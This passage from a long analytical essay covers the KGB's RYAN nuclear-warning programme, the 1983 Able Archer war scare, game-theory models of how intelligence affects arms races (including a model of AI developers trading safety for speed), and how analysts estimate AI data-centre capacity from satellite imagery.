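| 60 | Safe from an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model gave for 1984 |
| 40 | Critical; below this, dangerously inferior |

At first some KGB officers hoped that their technology would improve the Soviet score. According to Fischer, the KGB used a computer program in early 1981 to forecast that the Soviet Union was losing ground to the United States. The forecast came shortly before or around the time of Andropov's speeches, which suggests that it influenced them, but no document confirms this.

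A score like this depends as much on American power as on Soviet power. If Soviet power stayed at 60 while American power grew by a third, the score would fall to 45 (60 divided by 1.33). The model's estimate of the danger of attack would then have risen because the American economy had expanded or Congress had approved more weapons, whatever the American government intended. The difference between 45 and 40 also depended on how the KGB's experts weighted thousands of unlike things, such as missiles and currency reserves.

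The score was based on the assumption that a decisively stronger United States might attack. The United States had been far ahead in 1961 and had not attacked, which was a strong counterexample. A Soviet analyst could have answered that some American officials had considered a limited first strike that year, and that new American missiles would be more accurate. The board thought the worry had some basis in the weapons. In American simulations that tried to approximate VRYAN, Soviet forces hit by a surprise attack could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed for their wartime objectives. But the board had not seen VRYAN's data, so it could not know whether the model had calculated anything similar.

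In effect, VRYAN's score set how likely an attack seemed before RYAN's officers reported any signs of one. If the Politburo accepted that a falling score made an attack more likely, it would find each full car park more alarming. American analysts suggested in a secret 1988 estimate that the model's results may have contributed to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters. The board added that most senior Soviet leaders had trained as engineers and may have been drawn to a model presented as scientifically precise.

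The model may not have worked as smoothly as this description implies. Gordievsky said a similar model was in the Ministry of Defence, not the KGB, so there may have been two models, or one source may have been mistaken. In 1984 Shapkin, drawing on Soviet experience, warned the East Germans that computer projects might never be finished unless their designers first solved basic problems of software and compatibility. The KGB was still revising its plans for equipment to process RYAN reports.

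The board's report contains a statement that the Soviet Union would launch a pre-emptive attack within a few weeks of its VRYAN score falling below 40. Censors have blacked out the words that introduce the statement, so readers cannot tell who made the claim, how that person knew, or whether the board believed it. The board wrote that the model apparently had no connection to military operational plans, and it found no evidence that the Politburo had prepared contingency plans based on the scores.

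The purpose of the human search is also unclear. In the 1983 directive the Centre said that early warning would give the Soviet Union time for "retaliatory measures". The National Security Archive and Fischer take this to mean striking first. That interpretation is reasonable, since Soviet military doctrine favoured striking first, but with several days' notice Soviet leaders could also have moved to shelters, sent submarines to sea or made a public accusation. No published order shows which of these the KGB had in mind. No one has found a monthly RYAN report from November 1983, when NATO held the nuclear exercise Able Archer 83, and historians still dispute how frightened Soviet leaders were.

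Bernd Schaefer, who translated many of the Stasi files, thinks the growing programme may have increased Soviet anxiety and so contributed to Mikhail Gorbachev's turn towards disarmament, but he cites no document that shows this. In April 1989, more than a year after Gorbachev and Reagan signed a treaty to eliminate their medium-range missiles, the KGB was still compiling monthly reports on signs of a surprise nuclear attack.

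## How dangerous autumn 1983 was, and what a British agent changed

In November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and part of the Soviet air force went on alert. Some historians think Soviet leaders believed the exercise was cover for a real attack and came close to striking first. Others find no evidence that those leaders gave it much thought. KGB stations had received their first RYAN instructions, to look for signs of war, two years earlier. Gordievsky, Britain's agent in the KGB's London station, took part in this search, and Western governments learned from him how frightened Moscow might be.

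### Missiles, probes and an airliner

NATO planned to install American Pershing II ballistic missiles in West Germany at the end of 1983, along with slower cruise missiles in Britain and elsewhere, to counter the Soviet SS-20s aimed at western Europe. The United States put the Pershing II's range at 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Soviet specialists put it at 2,500. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, the Soviets calculated that the missile probably cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. In October Dmitry Ustinov, the Soviet Minister of Defence, told his Warsaw Pact colleagues that the new missiles were for a "decapitation strike", which would kill the leaders before they could order a reply.

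American forces had also been probing the Soviet border since early in Reagan's presidency. Aircraft flew towards Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute, forcing the Soviets to send up fighters. In April and May 1983 three carrier groups with 40 ships exercised in the Pacific, and naval aircraft made a mock bombing run over a Soviet military site on the small island of Zeleny. The NSA's internal historian, whom the National Security Archive quotes, wrote that such operations "were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". Andropov responded by ordering Soviet forces to shoot down any aircraft that crossed the border again.

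On 1 September a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner carrying 269 people after it strayed into Soviet airspace. An American reconnaissance aircraft had been flying nearby on a parallel route to observe a Soviet missile test. The NSA's historian had no doubt that Soviet controllers mistook the airliner for another reconnaissance aircraft, but the Reagan administration insisted that they must have known it was an airliner. American spying made the Soviet commanders' mistake more likely, though it does not excuse them.

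### The exercise and the alert

Able Archer was a yearly exercise that tested commanders and communications rather than troops. In the 1983 script, Soviet forces invaded West Germany on 4 November using chemical weapons. NATO replied with its own chemical weapons, then nuclear strikes on eastern European cities, and finally an all-out attack.

That year's version had some new features. In earlier years NATO's forces had been at general alert, on paper, from the start. In 1983 the planners sent messages that moved the forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert, and they tested new procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. Some American air crews taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. A Soviet listener could therefore have heard much of what he expected before a real war.

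Gordon Barrass, a former British intelligence official, dated the exercise from 2 to 11 November. A letter to the journal *Survival*, available in Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017), corrects him, citing a US Air Force report written after the exercise. The board gives the dates as 7 to 11 November, so some of the Soviet steps below began before the exercise did.

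| Soviet step | Less alarming explanation |
|---|---|
| Air units in East Germany and Poland stopped all flights except reconnaissance, 4–10 November | The national holiday on 7 November |
| Helicopters took nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them | Practice for loading times that commanders had set in October |
| Crews stood ready around the clock to take off within 30 minutes, with assigned targets | A precaution during any large NATO exercise |
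| Soviet aircraft flew more than 36 reconnaissance missions, more than in earlier years | Interest in the new procedures |
| Some missile units went on combat alert | The holiday, which is the reason their officers heard |

The board reports the first four steps. The fifth comes from a National Security Archive publication of an interview with Viktor Yesin, then a senior officer in the Soviet missile forces. He recalled that his headquarters received news of the exercise every six or eight hours. He also said with confidence that Marshal Ogarkov, the Chief of the General Staff, was in a protected command post at the climax of the exercise. Soviet commanders did not order a general alert.

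American officers saw only part of this. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Forces in Europe, noticed the higher Soviet readiness and recommended that American forces not raise their own. The board called his advice fortunate but ill-informed, since nobody had told him that Moscow was looking for signs of attack. If he had advised the opposite, Soviet observers would have seen American bombers actually preparing for war during the exercise. American analysts took another two weeks to learn the extent of the alert.

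### Propaganda or fear

In a May 1984 special estimate on the war scare, the US intelligence agencies said they strongly believed that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Their main evidence was that the Soviets had raised readiness only in selected air units and had taken no force-wide steps to prepare for war. They explained Soviet talk of war as propaganda to discredit American policy and stir up the peace movement.

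The suspicion was reasonable. Soviet leaders had spent years trying to stop the new missiles, and huge crowds in western Europe were demonstrating against them. But the analysts were much surer than their evidence allowed. They admitted in the same paper that they had not been able to study in detail how the Soviets judged recent NATO exercises and reconnaissance. The board also found that when analysts in 1984 had no information about a unit's readiness, they assumed it had not changed. In 1960 the Air Force had made the opposite assumption, treating gaps in the photographs as places where missiles might be.

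William Casey, the Director of Central Intelligence, sent Reagan a different view in June. His warning staff had listed signs that built up over a longer period, such as delayed troop rotations, longer military service and the army's refusal to help with the harvest. Casey pointed out that these steps were a heavy burden on the Soviet Union, which made its expressions of concern more credible. Reagan called the events "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, doubted that Soviet leaders could fear an American attack because he knew the idea was preposterous. In August the agencies repeated their May judgement in almost the same words.

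For its 1990 review, the board read hundreds of documents and conducted more than 75 interviews with American and British officials. It concluded that some Soviet leaders had genuinely feared an American first strike, and that the agencies had understated the danger in what they told the president. In its view, the United States may have unintentionally put its relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". The board was more cautious about Able Archer itself, writing that the depth of Soviet concern was hard to gauge.

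The board mainly objected to the agencies' method. The estimators had chosen the most likely explanation and argued for it. The board wanted them to set out each serious explanation, how likely it was, and how much harm would follow if the government wrongly rejected it. Even if propaganda was the most likely explanation in 1984, a government that wrongly dismissed real fear might have held an exercise that started a war, while wrongly believing in the fear would not have increased the risk of war. The board was right about that risk, but if the fear was a pose, a government that delayed its missiles to calm Moscow would have rewarded the pose. The argument is therefore strongest for small precautions, such as changing an exercise.

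### What the sceptics found

Historians who use eastern European records have mostly rejected the story of a near-war. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argues that Soviet leaders never considered striking first and that RYAN was still a research project in 1983. He found that East German officers knew Able Archer's script in advance and wrote that it did not reflect NATO's actual view of the world situation. Czechoslovak military intelligence gave the exercise little more than a page. Rainer Rupp, a Stasi agent at NATO headquarters, reported no sign that the alliance was preparing for war. Soviet officers also monitored the hourly test signal on NATO's nuclear release network and, according to a General Staff officer, believed they would recognise a real order.

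On this account, Warsaw Pact spying had a calming effect in November 1983, because the best-placed agents and listeners could see that NATO was only holding an exercise. The officers who compiled RYAN's lists of lit windows and blood drives had much weaker evidence.

Miles also cites a false alarm on 26 September, when a new Soviet satellite system reported a mass launch of American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, dismissed it at once, and the General Staff accepted his decision, which suggests that they were not expecting an attack. But this is one case, and it came six weeks before the exercise, so nobody can know what the General Staff would have decided if the alarm had sounded while aircraft in East Germany stood loaded.

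Politburo records point the same way. The Politburo met on 15 and 24 November and mostly discussed domestic matters, whereas it had held an emergency meeting the day after the airliner was lost. But Andropov was seriously ill, and the National Security Archive cites evidence that he governed from his hospital bed. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards reported no emergency visits. Neither side of this debate has a record of what Andropov said about the exercise.

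The Russian memoirs do not mention Able Archer 83, and most describe the airliner as the great danger of 1983. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the exercise caused little alarm, because Soviet officers generally did not know its name and treated it as the end of Autumn Forge, a months-long series of NATO manoeuvres. In a 1990 interview Marshal Akhromeyev, who had been Ogarkov's deputy, did not remember Able Archer but named Autumn Forge among NATO's most dangerous exercises. He also said that he had felt no immediate threat of war.

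Both sides cite the October 1983 talks between Kryuchkov of the KGB and Wolf of the Stasi. Kryuchkov said that the central decisions on RYAN had not yet been made, which supports Miles. He also confirmed that some KGB officers abroad already had to report every two weeks, so RYAN was more than research even though the computer system was unfinished.

### When the alert ended

The sceptics' strongest argument is about when the alert ended. Miles dates the end to 9 November, when the exercise's script moved on to nuclear weapons. Leaders who feared that the exercise might hide a nuclear attack would hardly have relaxed then. The board says that flights were suspended until 10 November and that the alert ended by the 11th, as the exercise closed, which is the timing one would expect from worried commanders. Much of the evidence for the later date is still secret. Yesin's account does not settle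 the matter, because he says only that his forces lowered their alert afterwards.

Miles also suggests that the Soviets raised their readiness partly to show Washington that they could respond. This fits badly with the board's finding that commanders ordered many of the steps in secret to avoid American detection, since a hidden alert could not have shown Washington anything. The secrecy makes sense if the Soviets wanted to be ready without provoking the attack they feared, though an army could also keep such steps secret out of habit.

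East German files also may not show what Soviet leaders intended. During these years the Warsaw Pact states agreed that Soviet leaders could commit all the alliance's forces on their own authority if there were an attack. Moscow therefore did not need to consult East Berlin about a strike, and a calm East German report shows what East German officers believed. American records show what Soviet units did, but analysts had to infer the reasons.

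Documents released later have strengthened the case that Soviet concern was real more than the case that war was close. On 19 November Ustinov wrote in Pravda, the party newspaper, that NATO exercises were becoming hard to distinguish from preparations for aggression. That alone could be propaganda, but the General Staff's confidential journal, read by Soviet officers, repeated the warning in February 1984 in a detailed study of the 1983 exercises that named Able Archer. Even there, the writer attributed part of the judgement to Western observers and could have been echoing Ustinov, his minister.

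Yesin's account is the most useful because he accepts parts of both stories. He said his colleagues knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not completely rule out a real strike. General Staff officers remembered great tension but no immediate threat. The National Security Archive, which disputes the sceptics' conclusions, concedes that there is no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent.

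The evidence therefore suggests that some Soviet forces took nervous precautions, but not that Moscow was about to attack. An accident, a false alarm or an American counter-alert might still have turned those precautions into something worse, though nobody can reliably estimate that risk.

### From London to Washington

Gordievsky gave the British the RYAN instructions and reports of growing fear in Moscow over Western behaviour, particularly the NATO exercise. Miles says Gordievsky's handlers found these reports hard to believe. British intelligence passed his information to a small circle around Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher.

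The British government raised the danger with Washington by March 1984. Its ambassador called on Lawrence Eagleburger, a senior State Department official, but was not entirely clear about the events, and the aide who knew most about them was abroad. The department's intelligence bureau had already given Eagleburger a sceptical briefing, which the responsible officer said was meant to "discourage the British". Some Americans suspected that the Foreign Office wanted Reagan to soften his speeches and delay the missiles. Officials in the British Ministry of Defence also had doubts. Gordievsky was probably the main source of the British warning, although censors have removed most of the board's description of it.

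Reagan had changed his tone two months earlier. In March 1983 he had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", but in a televised speech on 16 January 1984 he stressed the two countries' common interest in avoiding war and called for dialogue. He had already written in his diary on 18 November 1983, a week after Able Archer ended, that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States should tell them nobody intended to attack them.

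Reagan does not mention the exercise in the entry, and he had other sources for the idea. In December Jack Matlock, the White House specialist on the Soviet Union, passed on an American academic's report from Moscow that officials and ordinary people feared war. In October Reagan had watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, and wrote that it left him "greatly depressed". An election was due in 1984, and many voters and allies were anxious about war. His views had also changed less than the two speeches suggest, since he had already called for the eventual elimination of nuclear weapons in the "evil empire" speech.

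Gordievsky's reports may have reinforced these influences. According to Miles, the British shared some of his information with American intelligence before 1985, but not systematically. Reagan's surprise at Casey's memorandum in June 1984 suggests that nobody had yet given him a full account of the Soviet alarm. It is therefore reasonable to credit Gordievsky with informing the British, but not with causing the January speech.

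McFarlane's recollections show how unreliable such evidence can be. Citing an October 1989 interview with him, Miles writes that Reagan, Vice President Bush and the Joint Chiefs of Staff stayed out of Able Archer to signal that it was only a rehearsal. At about the same time, McFarlane told the board that he could not remember hearing anything about the exercise while in office.

Gordievsky's influence on American intelligence is easier to show. He fell under suspicion in 1985, and British officers smuggled him out of Moscow that July. In October a fuller report with KGB documents went to a restricted group in Washington. By June 1986 some analysts were taking the war scare more seriously, and in 1988 the agencies wrote that high-level political concern had led to the demand for RYAN reports. But they still expressed doubt in other estimates in 1987 and 1988, and the more favourable judgement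 appeared in a closely held annex that few policymakers saw.

Analysts had to ask whether the Soviets had meant the West to see the instructions. If RYAN was a deception, an agent with authentic documents could spread it without knowing. The agencies examined this possibility in July 1985 and strongly doubted that the Soviets had planned to leak official papers, partly because they could not control when or how the papers would come out.

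His reporting also had limits. With documents, he could prove what the KGB had asked its stations to look for, but as a deputy in London he could not know what the General Staff intended. He said that Moscow sent an urgent telegram on 8 or 9 November about an alert at American bases, but historians have not found a copy, and KGB officers who were in Washington did not remember it. These gaps cast more doubt on the link between RYAN and Able Archer than on RYAN itself.

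American espionage may have added to the Soviet alarm. The FBI told the board that in some operations, US agencies had used double agents, whom Moscow wrongly believed to be its own, to pass on material that the Soviets could read as signs of a plan to strike first. The board did not establish how much of this material Soviet leaders saw. It recommended that the government review its military exercises and intelligence collection.

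### What RYAN did to weapons programmes

There is little evidence that RYAN changed what the Soviet Union built. The board reports that Soviet military procurement rose by 5 to 10 per cent in 1983, apparently at the expense of civilian goods. Factories cut production of commercial aircraft by about 14 per cent to make more military transports, and some plants switched from tractors to tanks. The board linked this to a general concern with preparedness, not to RYAN reports. Reports of blood drives in London would not have helped planners choose between tanks and missiles, and the public American build-up already gave them reasons to order both.

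Fear had a clearer effect on readiness. In the late 1970s, tactical missile brigades needed a day or more to become fully ready. A new regulation required them to be ready within eight hours, and better storage sites halved the time it took to remove warheads. These changes let the Soviets use existing weapons sooner. RYAN was part of the same effort, but the board did not show that RYAN's reports caused the changes.

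Western knowledge of the Soviet fear did not stop the missile deployment either. The first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany in December 1983, before the British warning reached Washington. Andropov then withdrew his negotiators from the arms talks in Geneva, and the two sides did not agree to resume them until late 1984. The Soviets also prepared to put new nuclear missiles in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Both moves were responses to a deployment that NATO had announced publicly, so spying was not needed to provoke them.

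By mid-1984 the KGB was turning its attention to a different threat, a possible American breakthrough in weapons technology. The attack it expected had not come, and the board's members presumed that its long search had found no concrete sign of one. By late 1984, scientific and technical intelligence had the same priority as RYAN. In January 1985 the acting head of the London station tried to discuss RYAN with a senior colleague in Moscow, who answered with an expletive. Scientific and technical intelligence was more likely than RYAN to influence Soviet weapons design, though the board did not link it to any particular weapon.

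## When knowing more about a rival slows a race and when it speeds one

American intelligence improved between 1956 and 1961, and over the same period the government cut its B-52 production target but planned a growing Minuteman force. An example with invented numbers shows how the same knowledge can lead one government to order fewer weapons and another to order more.

Suppose a state must decide whether to match a weapon its rival may be building. Matching costs 40. If the rival builds and the state does not, the state loses 100. An uninformed state should build whenever the chance that the rival is building exceeds 40 per cent, because its expected loss from not building is then greater than the cost of matching. A perfectly informed state builds only when the rival does.

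| Chance that the rival is building | Uninformed state | Perfectly informed state |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always builds; average cost 40 | Builds half the time; average cost 20 |
| 30% | Never builds; average cost 30 | Builds 30% of the time; average cost 12 |

Information leaves the state better off in both rows. It halves how much an already frightened state builds, but it makes a relaxed state build some of the time. The bomber episode resembles the first row, because Charles Wilson cut his B-52 target after the estimate fell. Robert McNamara's situation in the mid-1960s was closer to the second. He expected the Soviets to stay far behind, and an accurate forecast would probably have led him to order more missiles.

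The example fits the Minuteman orders of 1962 badly. In the example, an informed state knows what its rival will do, but Corona showed only the bases that the Soviets had already started building.

The initial fear also depends on what each side expects of the other. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models two states that would almost certainly prefer that neither arms, but would each arm if they expected the other to. Each state also has a small chance of being determined to arm whatever happens. Under some conditions, that small chance makes a race certain. The most nervous governments arm in case the rival is determined to, calmer governments then arm to guard against the nervous ones, and so on until everyone arms.

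### Deterrence by doubt

A weak state may prefer that its rival know little. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power deciding whether to attack a small one. The small power can try to acquire advanced weapons, though it may fail, and it can admit or refuse inspectors, who never make mistakes. Some leaders of the big power would never attack and some always would. The rest are opportunists, who would attack an unarmed country but would attack an armed one only if they thought its leader was likely to do something reckless with the weapons.

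If inspections always reveal the truth, a small power without weapons exposes itself to attack by opportunists. In the cases the two economists focus on, it therefore always tries to arm. If it refuses inspections, opportunists may hold back because it might be armed. Weapons nobody can see are also worth less to their owner, because they help only if an attack comes, while visible weapons can prevent one.

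Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the small power would lose 100 in an attack, or 40 if it had the weapons. With inspections, suppose weapons would lower the chance of attack from 60 per cent to 10 per cent. They would then cut its average loss from 60 to 4, a gain of 56. Without inspections, if the chance of attack is 20 per cent with or without weapons, they would cut the average loss only from 20 to 8, a gain of 12. A programme that costs 30 therefore makes sense only with inspections. But the small power cannot safely give up arming altogether, because a big power that was sure it had done so would no longer hesitate to attack.

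Secrecy doesn't always reduce arming. If weapons are very expensive, the small power will not build them even under inspection, so the usual case for inspections holds. If they are cheap, it will probably build them anyway, and opportunistic big-power leaders would rather know whether it succeeded. Doubt about whether the small power is armed can leave every type of big-power leader better off only when the cost is in between.

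Khrushchev's missile boasts fit this model fairly well. He used doubt about Soviet strength as a partial substitute for ICBMs, and after the Gilpatric speech exposed him, the Soviet Union tried to put missiles in Cuba and later built hundreds at home. The order of events matches the model, although there is little evidence that exposure caused them. But the big power in the model can only attack or refrain, not buy weapons of its own. During the missile gap, Soviet secrecy gave the Americans a reason to build more weapons, even though it may have let Khrushchev build fewer.

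The two economists also apply the idea to Saddam Hussein. He told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction but rejected a suggestion that he remove all doubt, because he thought doing so would embolden his enemies. The 2003 invasion is an awkward case for the model, because a leader in the model who attacks under doubt would also attack a country he knew to be unarmed. Under the model, then, proof of disarmament could not have prevented the invasion.

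### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, think such proof could have prevented the war, but that Saddam refused to provide it because inspections would have endangered his regime. Inspectors would have had to search his palaces and question the office that both hid his weapons programmes and guarded his life, while the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. In recordings of his meetings, officials discuss this danger, and almost all the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sensitive places.

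The two political scientists generalise this problem in a model of two states, where one can arm in secret and the other can respond with war or weapons of its own. An agreement would spare both states arming and war, but only if monitoring is likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. Monitoring must also not reveal so much that the state doing it would rather exploit the other's weaknesses than keep the agreement.

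The more tempting it is to cheat, the more monitoring the agreement needs. Suppose a secret programme costs 2 and has a 10 per cent chance of producing a weapon worth 100, for an average gain of 8. Suppose also that the agreement saves the two sides 20 in total, and the monitoring side offers all of it as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses the reward if the programme succeeds, because the weapon then becomes known, or if it fails and the other side detects the attempt. If the other side detects one in three failed attempts, the cheater loses the reward 40 per cent of the time, which cancels the average gain of 8. If the weapon is worth 200, the other side must detect about 89 per cent of failed attempts. These figures leave out the model's discounting of future gains.

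Agreement is impossible when deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the monitored side can safely allow. If inspections revealed nothing of military use beyond whether a side was complying, the two sides could always agree, because they could inspect enough to deter cheating, however tempting it was.

| Arms under negotiation | What spying alone could verify | Danger from inspections | Result |
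|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1920s | Construction took years and was easy to see | Did not arise | Treaties without inspections |
| Armies and air forces, 1920s and 1930s | Little, because civilian aircraft and reservists could join the forces quickly | Britain feared exposing its low stocks | No agreement |
| Nuclear missiles and bombers, 1964 | Too little | Too great for either side; American officials feared exposing warhead secrets | No agreement |
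| ICBM launchers, 1972 | Satellites could count silos | Did not arise | SALT I |
| Medium-range missiles, 1987 | Too little, because launchers moved | Limited by the choice of procedure | Treaty with inspections |

The 1987 treaty shows how negotiators can reduce the danger. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. It later proposed to monitor one Soviet missile factory with a sensor that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of the others. Soviet leaders decided that their officers were resisting inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. The change of leadership in Moscow may have helped in another way too. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement*, political upheaval inside a country can make arms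 control possible.

The trade-off explains SALT I better than it explains the missile gap or RYAN. In Coe and Vaynman's model, spies can miss a weapons programme but never report one that does not exist, which rules out false alarms like the Air Force's over imaginary missiles or the KGB's over full car parks. Coe and Vaynman also assume that the military danger comes from inspections and that spying is a safer alternative. But photographs of Soviet silos helped the Americans target them, so spying brought some of the danger that Soviet leaders feared from inspectors.

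### When rivals know they are close

In a race to invent something, a state can gain time by taking risks that endanger everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability and chooses how careful to be, from 0 to 1. Its score is its ability minus its care, and the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster. "Enmity" measures how bad a rival's success is for a team, from 0, where the team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

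If both teams know each other's ability, the leader's care depends on its lead. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader's care level can be only 0.3, because if it were more careful, the second team would gain by cutting its own precautions to overtake it. The risk of disaster is then 70 per cent. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be fully careful. If each team knows only its own ability, weaker teams take more risks than stronger ones.

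The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams in two settings.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster: enmity 1, ability from 0 to 2 | Risk of disaster: enmity 0.5, ability from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's ability | 0% | 0% |
| Its own ability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' ability | 42% | 42% |

The race is safest when teams don't know whether they are strong or weak, because they then have too little to gain from taking risks. When enmity is high, knowing about the rival makes disaster more likely, because two teams are more likely to be close in strength than to both be weak. When enmity is lower, knowing about the rival makes disaster less likely, because a lead of only 0.5 is enough to make the leader fully careful.

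*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the highest score always wins. Its "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a small lead matters. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, 65 per cent when it is 6, and over 99 per cent when it is 50. When luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little, so states that discover they are close can still be careful without losing much chance of winning. In the paper's main simulation, with high enmity, knowing the rival's ability reduces the risk of disaster when decisiveness is below about 6 and increases it above that. In most of the paper's cases, a more decisive race is also more dangerous.

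The race for the atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939–40, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb was possible, and the United States secretly spent heavily on the project. The war also gave them reasons to hurry, so it is hard to separate its effect from that of their greater confidence.

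Emery-Xu and colleagues also apply their model to the missile gap, arguing that the Americans, believing they were behind, took a risky path they might have avoided if the Soviet Union had proved how few missiles it had. Their argument explains the alarm after 1957 better than it explains the missile orders that followed. In the model, a large and publicly known gap should calm both sides. Gilpatric's speech made America's lead public, but the planned Minuteman force still grew in the next budget, and the Soviets did not give up even though they were far behind. States in the model cannot respond to a gap by spending more, because chance fixes their ability at the start.

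The multiple-warhead race of the early 1970s fits both models better. By then each side could count the other's launchers, the totals were roughly comparable, and both were improving their warheads. But the two governments also signed SALT I in those years. Neither model allows rivals to make agreements, so neither can explain why similar, visible forces made a treaty easier to reach. The comparison with AI is also loose, because a government that buys more missiles is not necessarily taking less care to prevent a disaster.

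### Bias, theft and provocation

None of these models includes an intelligence service with a stake in what it reports. The state in the earlier example never builds when uninformed, because it puts the chance that its rival is building at 30 per cent. If its spies always detect a real programme but also raise a false alarm half the time when there is none, they will report a programme 65 per cent of the time. After such a report, the chance that the programme exists is 46 per cent, above the threshold of 40 per cent, so the state is right to build. It would then build 65 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as it would with perfect information.

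If the false-alarm rate is 80 per cent, an alarm has only a 35 per cent chance of being right, and a state that knew this would ignore the reports. A state that believed them would build 86 per cent of the time. During the missile gap, RAND's analysts could not discount the Air Force's figures in this way because they saw them without the other agencies' dissents.

The models also treat information as knowledge of how strong the rival is, but spies steal designs too. Stolen designs speed up a race directly, whatever either side believes about the other. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that Soviet spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two, but they assume what each state knows and leave spying itself for later work.

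The models also do not consider that a state may arm because its rival is spying on it. Suppose the flights or agents needed for perfect information alarm the rival and raise the chance that it builds from 30 to 50 per cent. The spying state, which would never have built without information, now builds half the time. But its average cost falls from 30 to 20, so it has good reason to keep spying even though both sides end up with more weapons.

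## What spying can and cannot count in a rival's AI programme

In 1961 American analysts could forecast the Soviet missile force because launch bases were large and slow to build. The nearest equivalent in AI is the data centre, a building or campus full of specialised chips for training and running AI models. Outsiders can count the large ones fairly well, but it is much harder to work out how capable the models inside are. A spy who gets close enough to find out may also be able to copy the models.

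### Data centres from above

*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a public list from the San Francisco research group Epoch AI, ranks sites by the electrical power their computing hardware can draw. In September 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts (MW). By early November the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle had passed it, at about 1,037 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

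Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how analysts tell a data centre from a warehouse in satellite pictures. They look for cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. They then identify the type of cooling, count the units and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and so roughly how much electricity the chips can use. At a Google site in Omaha they counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and calculated a capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit implied. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin they mistook another kind of cooler for cooling towers and got 1,500 MW, far too much for a building of that size. They expect about 80 per cent of their power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which for Colossus 2 means between about 680 and 1,320 MW.

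The method also works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) follows a site in Inner Mongolia that uses Huawei chips. Crews began clearing the land in October 2023, and the first building was running 20 months later. The analysts could tell because its turning fans left coloured smears in the picture. By August 2026 three buildings were running, with a combined 170 MW. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Epoch's analysts put the cooling of the four equipped buildings at 286 MW and compared this with the substation (304 MW) and the backup generators (230 MW).

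The database covers an estimated 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 78 per cent. In 1961, searching half the ground was enough to rule out a large missile force. Partial coverage is a bigger problem with data centres, because sites below 100 MW are hard to find and could together hold a great deal of computing capacity. A government could hide its programme across many of these sites if its engineers could train one model across several of them.

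### From megawatts to capability

Horinger has 18 per cent of the power of Colossus 2 but, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, only 7 per cent of its computing capacity, because the two sites use different chips. Nvidia's newest chips do about two and a half times as much computing as Huawei's for the same power, so a Chinese site with as much power as an American one would have about 40 per cent of its computing capacity. Analysts credit Horinger with 81,000 H100-equivalents, meaning that it would take 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips to match its performance. Satellite pictures do not show the chips, so the analysts estimated their type and number from Huawei's sales.

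The conversion from power to computing also goes out of date quickly. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, and the record for computing every seven. In a year, power grows by a factor of 2.3 and computing by a factor of 3.3, so each megawatt at the largest site provides about 1.4 times as much computing as a year earlier.

Training methods are a much larger source of error. Researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing, and these improvements cannot be seen from above. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that efficiency was improving by a factor of between 1 and 50 a year. A building with the same chips might therefore train no faster a year later, or it might do in one week the training that had taken it 50.

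A launcher was a much steadier unit, even after missiles came to carry several warheads. An analyst who ignored that change in the American ICBM force would have been wrong by a factor of two after about seven years, while one who ignores gains in AI efficiency could be wrong by a factor of 50 after one year.

A photograph also does not show how the owner uses the chips. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia to answer users' requests, and does not currently plan to train models on them. On Epoch's figures for the same type of chip, that would be about 80,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Horinger has now. From orbit, a site that answers users' requests would look much like one that trains the next model. Even for American sites, Epoch's analysts often cannot find out which company uses a data centre, or how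 much of it that company uses.

| Step in the estimate | What the analyst must assume | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| From cooling equipment to power | The type of cooler | Usually within a factor of 1.4 |
| From power to computing | Which chips are inside | A factor of 2.5 between Huawei's and Nvidia's newest |
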